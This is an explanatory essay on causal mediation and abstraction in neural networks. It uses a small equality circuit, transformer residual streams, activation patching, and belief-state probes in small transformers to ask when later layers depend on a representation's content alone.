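# Mediation in layered models: when later computation can use a representation without its history

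## What it means to use a representation without its history

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in numbers that earlier layers have produced and computes new ones, until the last layer gives the output. The numbers at any point in between are the model's activations, and an activation that stands for something, such as the fact that two shapes match, is a representation. Computation before a given point is upstream of it, and computation after that point is downstream. A mediator is an intermediate value through which the input affects the output. The question is whether a mediator's content alone determines what the downstream layers do, or whether an account of those layers must also include the upstream computation.

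The clearest example of using a representation without its history is a four-input circuit, the running example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). Each input, A1 to A4, is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way, and C compares B1 and B2.

The inputs have sixteen possible combinations, and each of the four settings of B1 and B2 has four possible histories. The inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 1 differ in every position, yet both give B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, which makes C equal to 0. Once B1 and B2 have their values, nothing else about the inputs can change C. If an experimenter set B1 to 1 by hand, C would be the same as if the first pair had matched.

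### The basic parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which are less tidy than this circuit. A transformer works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. That vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed entry in a table. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as reading and writing. The running vector is called the residual stream, and the path that carries the old vector past each block is called a skip connection.

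The MLP works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and in models that generate text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives an example using words that the model receives as two tokens. Before layer 1, the second position contains nothing about the first token, and swapping any component there between two inputs has no effect. Swapping the attention output at layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap between the two runs, more than swapping any other single component.

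Because of skip connections, whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless another layer actively removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A late layer can therefore use both an intermediate result and the original embedding. In the equality circuit, this would amount to an extra wire from A1 directly to C. Such a wire is a bypass, meaning a route from input to output that avoids the proposed mediator.

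### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that a layer "contains everything the later layers need" can mean any of three things. The full-state claim is that the whole state at one layer, across all token positions, determines everything the model computes afterwards in that pass. The part claim is that some part of the state is enough, such as one position, one attention head, or one direction in activation space. The description claim is that a statement about the state is enough. If the statement is "the first pair is equal", then any activation that fits it should lead to the same result downstream, regardless of its exact values or what produced them.

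The full-state claim holds by construction, so only the part claim and the description claim are open questions. People sometimes treat those two as certain because the full-state claim is.

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a transformer computes each layer's vectors from those at the layer before. Attention rescales each vector and multiplies it by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it may draw on, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The MLP then processes each position separately. The only other inputs are the model's trained parameters, which do not change between inputs, and the tokens' places in the sequence. So the vectors at one layer determine those at the next, and so on up to the output.

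They also gave SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers, the prompts "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", and replaced the whole residual stream of the French run with that of the Australian run at a single layer. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the output probabilities of the Australian prompt. The same happened at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It is hard to see how the test could have failed, because replacing everything a computation depends on replaces the computation. The result doesn't show where the state represents the Australian question, or in what form.

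Even the full-state claim depends on what the state includes, and it covers only a single pass. When the model produces another token, computation for that token starts at the lowest layer and uses the earlier tokens' lower-layer vectors, which the state at a higher layer may not preserve. Later computation can also depend on token positions. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed from the residual stream without the model's record of that window, accuracy on a standard test fell from 49.2 percent to 25.0 percent, about chance.

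A newer design, described by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Residuals*, replaces the plain running sum with attention over the outputs of earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) groups this with other designs that let later layers retrieve earlier representations. Some large models now use versions of it. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes one that groups layers into blocks, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports one in which each layer attends to the finished blocks before it and to a partial sum of its own block. In such a model, the vector that enters a layer is no longer the whole state, but the full-state claim is again true by construction if the state includes the stored block outputs.

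### Why one token position is not enough

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and someone proposes the layer-12 vector at the last position as the mediator for the model's next word. From layer 13 on, attention at that position still draws on the other nine positions. Their vectors also depend on the input, so information could bypass the proposed mediator through any of them. A set of activations is a full cut when every route from input to output passes through it. The last position alone is a full cut only after the final attention block.

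Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, show the spread using short family stories. One story introduces Michael's son John and then John's sister Elizabeth, and stops just before stating what Elizabeth is to Michael. The model should supply "daughter". The researchers changed one relationship word in a story so that the model's answer changed. They then ran the changed story again with one vector, at one position and one layer, taken from the original run. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. They measured how far it restored the original answer.

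Patching must fully restore the original output at the embedding of the changed word, since the two stories differ nowhere else at that stage, and at the last token after the final layer. Between those points, the effect depends largely on the model. In versions of GPT-2 fully retrained on the task, patching either the changed word or the last token had little effect across a long stretch of layers, because the information had moved into the vectors of other words. Putting "brother" back in place of "uncle" had much less effect than the reverse, because the retrained models attend more to "uncle" and its influence had reached other positions before the patch.

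Patching positions one at a time can miss an effect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that attention at layer 18 had no visible effect when single positions were patched, but a prominent one when all 34 were patched at once, because its small contributions added up.

Position is only one way to divide the state. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the candidates. Whole layers are few and carry a lot of information, but knowing that a layer contains the relevant information explains little. Single neurons are easy to examine individually, but many respond to several unrelated things. Directions that combine many neurons tend to fit human concepts better, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding one usually requires training an additional component on top of the model. Sufficiency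 would explain more if the part were smaller, but there are also more routes around a smaller part.

### When a description is enough

The part claim can be true when the description claim is false, and vice versa. The exact numbers in one attention head might determine a result even though no short statement about them does. It is also possible that a true statement about the whole state determines the result, even though no single part of the state does.

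Geiger and colleagues give an example of success by building the equality circuit as a tiny neural network. For the first pair of inputs, two hidden units each subtract one input from the other, in opposite orders, and replace negative results with 0. The next layer gives both units the same weights, so only their sum affects later computation.

| First pair | The two hidden units | Their sum | Content |
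|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | equal |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | equal |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | unequal |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | unequal |

The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are different states with the same content, "unequal", and all later computation treats them alike. If a is the sum for the first pair and b is the sum for the second, the output is |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), or 0 if that is negative. An output of 0 means that the two pairs stand in the same relation. The output is 0 when both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and 0.01 when only one is equal. On inputs of 0 and 1, the description "unequal" is therefore as sufficient for computing the output as the exact activation. This is mediation by content, and the rule that assigns "equal" or "unequal" to each activation is the content map.

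The same weights show how this description can fail. When the inputs are 200, 0, 1, 0, both pairs are unequal, so the output should be 0. But a is 200 and b is 1, and the formula gives 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The output depends on the size of the difference, which the word "unequal" leaves out. A description claim always applies to some range of inputs, and it can be exactly true inside that range and false just outside it.

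When a network learns the task from examples, its units are not labelled with the variables they represent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) looked for the two equality variables, B1 and B2, in a trained three-layer network. Geiger and colleagues recount that no set of individual neurons corresponded to these variables, but rotating the axes of a hidden layer was enough to reveal them.

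### What the later layer needs and what an observer needs

Computing C requires the value of B1, but not the information that B1 is about the first pair. A person who finds a 1 at that spot in the circuit can see the value but still has to work out what it means, by looking upstream at what makes it 0 or 1 and downstream at what it affects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this distinction as one between the vehicle, which is the internal state that has the causal effects, and the content, which is the condition in the world that the state represents.

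Suppose A3 and A4 represent the expressions on two faces. Both faces are smiling, so B2 should be 1, but we set it to 0 by hand. C then computes exactly what it would if the expressions differed. An observer can tell that the 0 is a mistake only by comparing it with the input. Geiger and colleagues hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be mistaken in this way. So we may need an activation's history to say what it means and whether it is true, even though that history adds nothing to an account of what the next layer does with it.

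Conversely, an observer can find information that the model never uses. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit with the same inputs and outputs. Its first middle variable, D1, records whether the first pair is equal. Its second, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. An observer can always work out whether the last pair is equal by comparing D1 with D2, although no later step makes that comparison. The same could happen in real networks. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a layer may separate two groups of inputs cleanly and a later layer may map both to the same output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls for separate evidence that a feature is encoded, that a decoder of a given kind can recover it, and that intervening on it changes behaviour along the proposed route.

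Whether anyone can explain a large model part by part depends on the description claim. Elhage and colleagues describe the aim as breaking models into pieces that a human can interpret. If the claim holds at some point in the model, one explanation can cover how the early layers arrive at "the first pair is equal", and another can cover what the later layers do with it. The two explanations need to share only that phrase. Compositionality, the idea that the meanings of parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole, could then apply inside the model.

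The claim also helps predict how a system will handle new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has solved the task with shapes and faces and now sees arrows pointing up or down. If the child's procedure is the equality circuit, the child only has to set B2 correctly from the arrows, and the rest follows as before. If the claim fails, an account of the later layers has to include where each value came from, and a new kind of input may need a new account.

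None of this works if the observer may choose any content map. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and co-workers showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The second circuit implements the first by that standard, even though it never uses a separate verdict on the last pair. Geiger and colleagues accept the result as a minimal notion of implementation but doubt that such a mapping will predict what a system does with inputs nobody has tried.

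## The exact conditions for complete mediation

To test whether a mediator is complete, an experimenter has to vary it independently of the input. Let h(x) be the activation that the upstream computation produces from input x, and let f(x, z) be the output when the input is x and the experimenter sets the activation to z. An ordinary run on x gives f(x, h(x)). An interchange intervention gives f(x, h(x′)), using the activation from a run on another input, x′.

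### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses these mixed runs to define three effects of changing the input from x to x′. Each effect is a difference from the ordinary output on x.

| Effect | What the experimenter changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Total | the input, and the mediator with it | f(x′, h(x′)) − f(x, h(x)) |
| Direct | the input only | f(x′, h(x)) − f(x, h(x)) |
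| Indirect | the mediator only | f(x, h(x′)) − f(x, h(x)) |

Mediation is complete if the indirect effect equals the total effect for every choice of x and x′.

One of their examples is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three hidden units. The first holds x1 − x2 and the second holds x2 − x1, with 0 in place of a negative result. The third holds x1 + x2. The output is half the sum of the three units. For the inputs 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

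Suppose we test the first two units as the mediator by changing the 5 to a 4. The three units now hold 1, 0 and 7, and the output is 4, so the total effect is −1. If we change only the first two units to their new values, the output is half of 1 + 0 + 8, or 4.5, so the indirect effect is −0.5. If we change the input but hold those two units at their old values, the output is half of 2 + 0 + 7, also 4.5, so the direct effect is −0.5, and this half of the total effect goes through the third unit. With all three units as the mediator, the indirect effect is −1 and the direct effect is 0.

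The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the output is a plain sum, but in general they don't. In the equality circuit with B1 as the mediator, for example, they can add up to 2 when the total effect is 0. Changing the inputs from 0, 0, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 1, 1 changes B1 from 1 to 0 and B2 from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 0 and the total effect is 0. Changing B1 alone makes B1 and B2 both 0 and the output 1, so the indirect effect is 1. Changing the inputs while holding B1 fixed makes B1 and B2 both 1 and the output 1, so the direct effect is also 1.

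*MediEncoder* (2026) uses a decomposition in which the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect. It keeps the same direct effect but measures the indirect effect at the new input, as f(x′, h(x′)) − f(x′, h(x)). In the circuit, this indirect effect is −1, which cancels the direct effect. An indirect effect is therefore not a reliable measure of a mediator's percentage share of the total, and a total effect of zero doesn't show that the mediator has no effect.

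### Why complete mediation means that the input has no arrow of its own

*Causal Abstraction* connects these effects to a simplified model containing only the input X, the mediator Z and the output Y. We get this model by marginalization, which removes every other part of the network and links each removed part's causes directly to its effects, so no influence is lost. If we remove the third unit of the network above, the output becomes half of (first unit + second unit + x1 + x2). The inputs now appear in the output's formula, which a diagram shows as an arrow from X to Y. Any path that bypasses Z becomes part of this arrow, whether it runs through another token position or along a skip connection.

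According to Geiger and colleagues, the mediator is complete exactly when that arrow is missing. (Their printed remark swaps the two letters and has "X is not a child of Y", but the diagram beside it makes the meaning clear.) The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs. Both formulas subtract f(x, h(x)), so that term cancels and leaves

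f(x, h(x′)) = f(x′, h(x′)).

If x′ is fixed and x varies over all inputs, the right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. With the mediator set to h(x′), the output is therefore the same for every input x. This means the output depends only on the mediator z, and we can write it as g(z), where g is the downstream computation. For the converse, suppose there is no direct arrow from input to output, so that the output is g(z). Then both sides of the equation are g(h(x′)), and the indirect effect equals the total effect.

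The indirect effect must equal the total effect for every pair of input values, in both directions, because equality for one change doesn't establish complete mediation. Suppose the input is a single bit, the mediator copies it, and the output is 1 only if the input and the mediator are both 1. The input then has its own arrow to the output. When the input changes from 1 to 0, the total and indirect effects are both −1, because a 0 in the mediator is enough to switch the output off. When the input changes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 1 but the indirect effect is 0. An experimenter who tried only the first change would wrongly report complete mediation. Measuring direct effects has the same problem, because the direct effect of changing x to x′ is zero exactly when the indirect effect of changing x′ to x equals the total effect of that reverse change.

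Interchange interventions can also miss an arrow that the definition includes. *Causal Abstraction* draws an arrow from X to Y if changing X would change Y at any setting of the other variables, but interchange interventions reach only the activations that some input produces. In the network above, the first two hidden units can never both be positive. If the output used the raw input only when both were positive, the arrow would exist by definition, but no interchange intervention would detect it. The equivalence is exact once we restrict the mediator to values that occur. This restriction is harmless for explaining what the model does on its inputs, but filling a layer with zeros or noise may produce values outside it.

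A designer can also leave the arrow out from the start. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network in which every path from input to output passes through a layer of concepts. This guarantees complete mediation by the exact numbers in that layer, though the final step may still use information in a number beyond what its label means.

### When the content is enough

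Let t be the content map, so that t(z) is the content of the activation z. Given complete mediation, the content is enough if, for all activations z and z′ that can occur,

t(z) = t(z′) implies g(z) = g(z′).

The content t(z) of an activation z mediates the output g(z) when any two activations with the same content lead to the same output. There is then a function k from contents to outputs with g(z) = k(t(z)), which means that g factors through t. We can find k for a given content by applying g to any activation with that content. The output on input x is k(t(h(x))), so the upstream computation h affects the output only through the content it delivers. If t keeps every number in the activation, the condition holds trivially and mediation by content is the same as complete mediation.

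The proposed mediator is often only part of the state. The downstream computation then also takes the rest of the state, r, as input, so the condition becomes g(z, r) = g(z′, r) for every r that can accompany the two activations. The same content can therefore be sufficient for some values of r but not for others.

Total cholesterol is a well-known medical example of a variable that fails this condition. It combines the cholesterol in low-density and high-density lipoproteins (LDL and HDL), and the same rise in the total can come from either. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) traces part of the old dispute over whether a high-cholesterol diet is good or bad for the heart to this ambiguity. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a more abstract example, in which a summary variable is built from two quantities and only the first affects anything downstream. The effect of raising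 the summary by a given amount therefore depends on which quantity we change. The paper suggests that many summary variables in everyday causal talk are like this, and that it is hard to find any consistency condition they meet.

In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) put two states in the same class exactly when they have the same effects under intervention. This is the coarsest a content map can be without losing causal information. They tested the method on a simulated experiment with images and 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the image made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made them fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. The position of the bars and the noise in the pixels had no effect, so the right description of an image has just four values: horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither.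 Their algorithm recovered these values from 10,000 images because it grouped the images by their effects rather than by appearance.

However, this recipe can give a useless result when applied to a whole layer. If B1 and B2 together are the mediator for C, the coarsest sufficient grouping puts 1, 1 with 0, 0 and puts 1, 0 with 0, 1. The content is then whether the two pairs stand in the same relation, which is the final output. The exact numbers also satisfy the factoring condition, so both its finest and coarsest solutions are uninformative. "The first pair is equal" is a better content because it must determine C when combined with either value of B2. For each of those values, B1 = 1 and B1 = 0 lead to opposite outputs, so no coarser description of B1 is sufficient.

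A content map can also fail before we consider the downstream computation. Researchers usually assign contents based on what produced an activation, so an activation means "equal" because an equal pair produced it. *Causal Abstraction* points out that two inputs may produce the same activation even though the simple model gives them different values. The map t would then have to assign two contents to one activation, which no map can do. We could determine which content was meant only from the history. The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so they could not treat the two cases differently.

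### The small network with numbers

The tiny equality network in the paper on computational explanation by Geiger and colleagues shows complete mediation without mediation by content. Here a and b are again the differences within the first and second pair. Between them and the output is a second hidden layer of four units, which hold a − b, b − a, a and b, with 0 in place of negative numbers. The last step combines these into the formula from before:

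|a − b| − 0.99(a + b).

The final step turns negative values into 0, and 0 means "same relation".

| a | b | Contents | Second hidden layer | Value before the final step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | unequal, unequal | 2, 0, 3, 1 | −1.96 | same relation (right) |
| 199 | 1 | unequal, unequal | 198, 0, 199, 1 | 0 | same relation (right) |
| 300 | 1 | unequal, unequal | 299, 0, 300, 1 | 1.01 | different relation (wrong) |
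| 300 | 0 | unequal, equal | 300, 0, 300, 0 | 3 | different relation (right) |

The first three rows have identical contents, but the third verdict differs from the other two because the content leaves out the sizes of a and b. Everything still goes through the first hidden layer, so the difference isn't due to a bypass.

Suppose both pairs are unequal and a is the larger difference. The verdict is right if a − b ≤ 0.99a + 0.99b, which simplifies to 0.01a ≤ 1.99b, or a ≤ 199b. By symmetry, the description is sufficient as long as the larger difference is no more than 199 times the smaller. The rest of the state also matters. When b is 0, as in the last row of the table, the value is 0.01a, which is positive for any unequal first pair, so the content "unequal" gives the right verdict at any size.

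We can repair the description by limiting the inputs or by adding detail to the content. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the problem cannot arise. Alternatively, the content could be "unequal by 300". This kind of description works for all inputs, but it nearly repeats the activation.

*Causal Abstraction* has a larger version in which the inputs are a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each represented by two numbers. The formula is the same, with 1 − ε in place of 0.99. (The paper labels a positive output True, which reverses its own description of the task.) The difference between two unlike shapes is now the sum of the differences in their two numbers. This sum lies between about 1.30 and 1.62, so the ratio never exceeds about 1.24, far below 199. The task has only 81 possible inputs, so the researchers could check every case with code. The network and the equality circuit agree on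 all 81 inputs, on the 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source of swapped activations, and on the 531,441 combinations with two sources.

### Every activation, for one task, within a tolerance

A complete check like that is impossible for a language model, and a sample can miss rare failures. Suppose the inputs to the small network are whole numbers from 0 to 200. The description fails only when one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1, which happens for 1,600 of roughly 1.6 billion possible inputs, or about one in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly find no error. But sufficiency must hold for every activation that can occur, so one failure refutes it. Someone who relies on the description to predict the model will also have no warning when such an input arrives.

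Whether a description is sufficient also depends on the task. *Causal Abstraction* uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because the target is crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is the right description for this bird, but it would be too coarse for one that pecks only at crimson. In the small network, "equal" or "unequal" is enough to decide whether the two pairs stand in the same relation, but not to decide which pair differs more.

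Even for one network and one set of inputs, whether mediation is complete depends on what counts as the result. Suppose the second pair is equal and *a* ranges from 1 to 5. The contents are always "unequal, equal" and the verdict is always right, but the output rises from 0.01 to 0.05. This description of the contents therefore determines the verdict but not the numerical output.

*When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a compressed summary of data in a causal study can be good enough for comparing two treatments but inadequate for working out how much of the difference passes through a mediator. It also proves that, for any summary that loses information, there are possible worlds in which the original data look exactly alike, but the summary is sufficient in one and gives wrong effects in others. No score based on those data alone can tell these worlds apart. We therefore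 cannot judge a content map of activations by how well it lets us reconstruct them alone, and also have to know what the later layers do with them.

In practice, researchers allow activations with the same content to lead to outputs that differ by at most a tolerance η. When a ranges from 1 to 5, a tolerance of 0.04 would cover the whole spread. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly defines an interpretation as η-faithful if its output is less than η away from the circuit's. The paper adds that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

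We can't interpret a tolerance well without knowing whether it limits the average error or the worst one. An example in *Causal Abstraction* compares a model that adds whole numbers with a simplified one that adds only multiples of ten. For 12 + 13, the simplified model adds 10 and 10 and gets 20, which matches 25 rounded down. For 17 + 15 it also gets 20, but the true sum, 32, rounds down to 30. The simplified model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which is true of 45 in every 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst is 10. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used both measures. An average suits a question about typical behaviour, but a safety claim about rare inputs needs the worst case. Measuring either at one layer is not enough to determine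 how errors grow over many layers.

### Causal abstraction

So far the conditions have concerned one mediator and one output. A simplified model usually has several variables, and we want all of them to match the detailed model at once. Causal abstraction is the theory of when they do. It starts with a low-level model L, such as a neural network, and a high-level model H, such as the equality circuit. A map τ turns states of L into states of H, and a map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

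τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i).

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that running part of the network and then translating should give the same value as translating first and then running the simple algorithm. When this equality holds exactly, H is an exact transformation of L, a notion that goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017).

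In one such comparison, the small network receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, so both pairs are unequal. We then set the first two hidden units to 0, the value each has for an equal pair. Now a is 0 and b is 1, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "different relation". The matching intervention in the circuit sets B1 to 1 while B2 stays at 0, so C is 0, which agrees with the network's output.

The factoring condition is the one-step case of this equation. Let g be the low-level step, k the high-level step, t the content map, and u the rule for reading the output (for example, "at most 0 means same"). For an activation z, the equation becomes u(g(z)) = k(t(z)). Two activations with the same content give the same right-hand side, so their outputs must also read the same. Méloux and colleagues state this requirement for the general case, where a high-level value usually corresponds to many low-level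 states and the equation must hold for each of them.

Constructive abstraction is a stricter kind, and it best fits the hope of explaining a model part by part. It divides the low-level variables into clusters that don't overlap, one for each high-level variable, and may leave over a group with no high-level counterpart. Each cluster has its own content map. In the small network, the first two hidden units form the cluster for B1, and their content is "equal" if the two units hold the same number. The next two units do the same for B2. The output unit corresponds to C, and the second hidden layer is the leftover group. *Causal Abstraction* proves that three operations are enough to describe any such simplification: leaving variables out, merging variables into one, and merging values that correspond to the same high-level value.

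A bypass is easiest to miss in the leftover group, the variables the explanation ignores. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with known explanations and deliberately broken versions of them, then tried more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Only causal scores reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when they included interventions on the ignored variables. However, an effect from such an intervention doesn't by itself show a bypass. In the small network, changing the second hidden layer directly would alter the output, although that layer is just a step on the way from B1 and B2 to C.

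A common shortcut is to count how often the network and the high-level model give the same output after matching swaps. Méloux and colleagues warn that even a perfect score doesn't establish abstraction, because it compares only the outputs, and intermediate variables may still differ. *PLOT* (2026) likewise treats a high score as support for the match only on the pairs tested.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a mechanism-level condition stronger than constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares what the two models produce after interventions. The stronger condition also requires each mechanism of the high-level model to correspond to its own arrangement of low-level components, and the equation must hold for each such piece on its own. This is closer to what we want from a part-by-part explanation, because we could check the piece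 that computes B1 separately from the piece that computes C. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real examples meet this condition.

### Translation to new variables

Constructive abstraction needs separate clusters of variables, and a trained network may mix its variables across the same neurons. A translation rewrites the state in new variables without losing anything, so that we can always recover the original numbers. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a network that outputs 1 only if two input bits are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the bits in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

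| Input bits | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Neither neuron corresponds to either bit. If we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate equals one bit, and constructive abstraction applies. To change the first bit from 1 to 0 while the second stays at 1, an experimenter must change both neurons' activations, from 1.28 and 0.60 to 0.34 and 0.94. Distributed alignment search uses this idea to find such rotations in trained networks.

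Other translations make interventions more complicated. In the alternative equality circuit, where D1 is the first pair's verdict and D2 the final answer, a translation can recover the second pair's verdict by comparing D1 and D2. But to set the first pair's verdict to 1 without changing the second pair's, we must both set D1 to 1 and replace the rule for D2 so that it compares only A3 and A4. Geiger and colleagues still count this as a legitimate translation, and they define implementation as a translation followed by a constructive abstraction. How much a claim of implementation explains therefore depends on which translations we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that with no limits on translations, such a claim becomes almost empty.

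## Statistical summaries that can replace the past

Suppose we toss a coin whose chance of landing heads, p, is unknown, and we start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The sequence heads, heads, tails (HHT) has probability p × p × (1 − p), and THH has probability (1 − p) × p × p. These probabilities are equal, so the two sequences change our estimate of p in the same way. With this prior, the chance that the next toss lands heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for both sequences.

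The counts, two heads and one tail, are a sufficient statistic for the later tosses. Once we have them, the order of the past tosses adds nothing:

P(future | counts, sequence) = P(future | counts).

The future is conditionally independent of the sequence given the counts, so an ideal predictor needs only the counts. This resembles mediation by content, with the counts as the content, but complete mediation concerns what happens inside a particular network when someone intervenes on it.

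Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the later question. The counts give only a 2/3 chance that the first toss was heads, although it was heads in HHT and tails in THH. Other questions need less than the counts. To predict just the next toss, the probability of heads, 3/5, is enough, and five heads and three tails give the same probability. Updating that prediction after each new toss requires the counts, because one more head raises the probability to 4/6 (about 0.67) for the short history and 7/11 (about 0.64) for the long one.

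### Belief states

Unlike the coin's bias, which never changes, the hidden state in a hidden Markov process changes at random from step to step. It produces the tokens that an observer sees. The observer's belief state lists the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any function of the history that is a sufficient statistic for predicting all future tokens.

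*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. If an observer joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1, these must be the fixed 0 and 1, so a random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. Both observers think the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first is certain that the token after that will be 0, while the second gives 0 a 1/4 chance. As with the coin, a one-step forecast leaves out information that later forecasts need.

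If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after a new token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Each entry of the table T(x) is the probability that the process produces x while moving from one given hidden state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula uses only the old belief and the new token, so an ideal observer can forget all the earlier tokens.

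### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes they had designed, so they could calculate the correct belief for every input. Their main process, Mess3, has three tokens and three hidden states, so a belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that token sequences can produce form a fractal pattern. They fitted a linear regression, called a probe, from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief. The probe reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It still worked when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

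Their second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. No single layer's activations fit these states well, but the activations of all layers joined together did. Distances between the beliefs read from the network closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed differences in the next-token forecast much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens. It could lose them by the last layer without harming those predictions, because attention at later positions can read the lower layers.

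These results show that the beliefs are readable. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out the updates.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 adds up a separate correction from each token so far, as if that token were the only evidence. This differs from the chain suggested by the update formula, in which each position takes the belief from the position before. A token's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each step back, 0.55 in one of their processes. The sums form a fractal of their own, which the MLP then turns into something close to the correct beliefs.

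In such a network, the computation at position 10 uses the tokens directly, not the finished belief at position 9, even though that belief would be enough for an ideal observer. A sufficient statistic for the data therefore need not be a mediator in the model that predicts them.

### Readable beliefs and used beliefs

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a causal test on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They changed the final activation so that the probe would output a chosen belief, then checked whether the next-token probabilities changed to match that belief. They compared three ways of choosing the directions to change.

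| How they chose the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for directions that change the output correctly | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe had almost no effect on the output. The reason is in the formula for a regression weight. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

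covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty).

Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies can get an enormous weight if its fluctuations happen to track the belief. In the ordinary probe, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5 percent of the squared weight. The penalty removes such directions. Emneby and colleagues used the intervention results to choose the penalty's size, but they fitted each candidate probe only to read the belief. The probe they chose was still within 29 degrees of the directions the causal search found, while the ordinary probe was almost at right angles to them.

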